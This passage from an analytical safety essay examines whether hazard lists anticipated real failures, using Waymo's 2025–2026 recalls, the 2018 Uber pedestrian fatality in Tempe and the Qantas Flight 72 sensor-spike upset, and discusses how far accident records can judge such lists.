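The problem continued. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that the department said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed lanes and police hand signals. The company said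 that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

The November failures come closest of any here to "listed and tested", since Waymo had just rewritten its software for this hazard and presumably tested the result. They also show that a car can learn to handle some cases of a listed hazard and still fail on others, because an entry like "road works" covers many layouts, including a sign on a ramp and a gap between two cones.

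The recall report does not give the number of times a car correctly turned away from a closed freeway ramp or lane, so the 13 events cannot be converted into a failure rate per closure encountered. If Waymo's cars encountered closed ramps or lanes 200 times between 11 April and 18 May, the rate was 6.5%, but with 20,000 encounters it would be 0.065%. A rate per trip is a poor substitute. Waymo's January letter gives a figure of more than 450,000 driverless trips a week, which would make about 2.4 million in that period, or roughly five events per million trips, but most of those trips went nowhere near a closed freeway lane. The recall report therefore cannot be used to support or refute the level claim.

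The events also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure tend to make the same mistake. Such dependence makes Good–Turing estimates from a failure log too low.

### A person pushing a bicycle

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

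The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent needless braking, used up most of the remaining time.

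The relevant list is the set of categories and assumptions in Uber's software. It included pedestrians and bicycles, and the car drove on plenty of roads without crossings, but the list did not cover pedestrians crossing those roads. This conclusion is fairly clear because the investigators could examine the software's design and its record of the last few seconds, whereas the public has only the company's short account of the Waymo cases.

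Perception was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of the road, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. In other cases, perception may not have failed at all. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus, or were about to, and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, November 2026) reported that the regulator was looking into whether the remedy had worked. If the cars saw the bus and set off too early, a list of image conditions would not have helped much.

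### Qantas Flight 72

Lists for simple sensors can have gaps too. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down, then did so again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause in its 2011 report, *In-flight upset*.

The aircraft had three units that supplied its flight-control computers with the angle of attack, the quantity that the vane in the earlier example measures. The computers guarded against bad data as follows:

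1. They compared each unit's value with the median of the three. If one differed too much for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. They normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2.
3. If either of those two values strayed too far from the median, they kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the live values.

These rules handled the faults the designers had expected. A long error led the computers to reject the unit, and a brief spike was over before they used live values again. On Flight 72, however, unit 1 sent many brief spikes. One started the 1.2-second wait but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. Another was present when the wait ended, so the computers treated it as a valid reading.

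The false reading was 50.6°, while the true angle was about 2.1°. Their average is about 26°, which in normal flight would mean the aircraft was about to stall. The computers therefore pushed the nose down, as they should in a real stall.

The designers' list included a single spike and a lasting error, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB concluded that Airbus's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes. The vane was working, but the unit had most likely attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. The investigators never found the trigger. An engineer who listed only the ways a vane can break would have missed the fault. A test programme of any normal length would also have missed it, since this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340.

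But the repair was easier than in the vision cases. Once the investigators knew the pattern, Airbus could redesign a short set of rules about a few numbers and check that two spikes no longer got through, whatever their spacing. Waymo had no similarly simple way to describe every closed lane.

### How far the verdicts can be trusted

These cases are known because something went wrong. NHTSA's Tesla investigation began with crash reports, so it contains none of the drives on which FSD coped with low sun. An unlisted condition that every system handles easily will never appear in such a record, so accidents cannot show what share of unlisted conditions are dangerous. Accidents can disprove a claim that a list is complete, but five chosen cases are almost no evidence of how often lists leave something out.

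The verdicts can also easily change with how broadly an entry is read and how specifically the accident is described. The entry "occlusion", for example, means that something hides part of the scene. Dust can hide the car ahead, water can hide the road surface, and a bicycle can hide part of the person pushing it. After the fact, the entry seems to cover all three, although few testers who read it beforehand would have photographed a flooded road. The CV-HAZOP entry about incomplete models is even broader. A defender of the lists can nearly always find a matching entry, such as "standing water" for the flooded lane on a faster road. A critic can nearly always describe the accident in enough detail that nothing matches, in this case by calling it an unlisted combination of standing water and a faster road.

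A fairer comparison would fix the meaning of each entry in advance. The makers of a list could publish test images for each entry, and judges could then decide, without seeing others' verdicts, whether a later accident resembled any of the images closely enough to count as listed. Fog would probably still count in the Tesla case, because several suites contain pictures of it. Glare might not, because a tester could satisfy the entry "sun's height and direction" with a photograph of a low sun behind the car.
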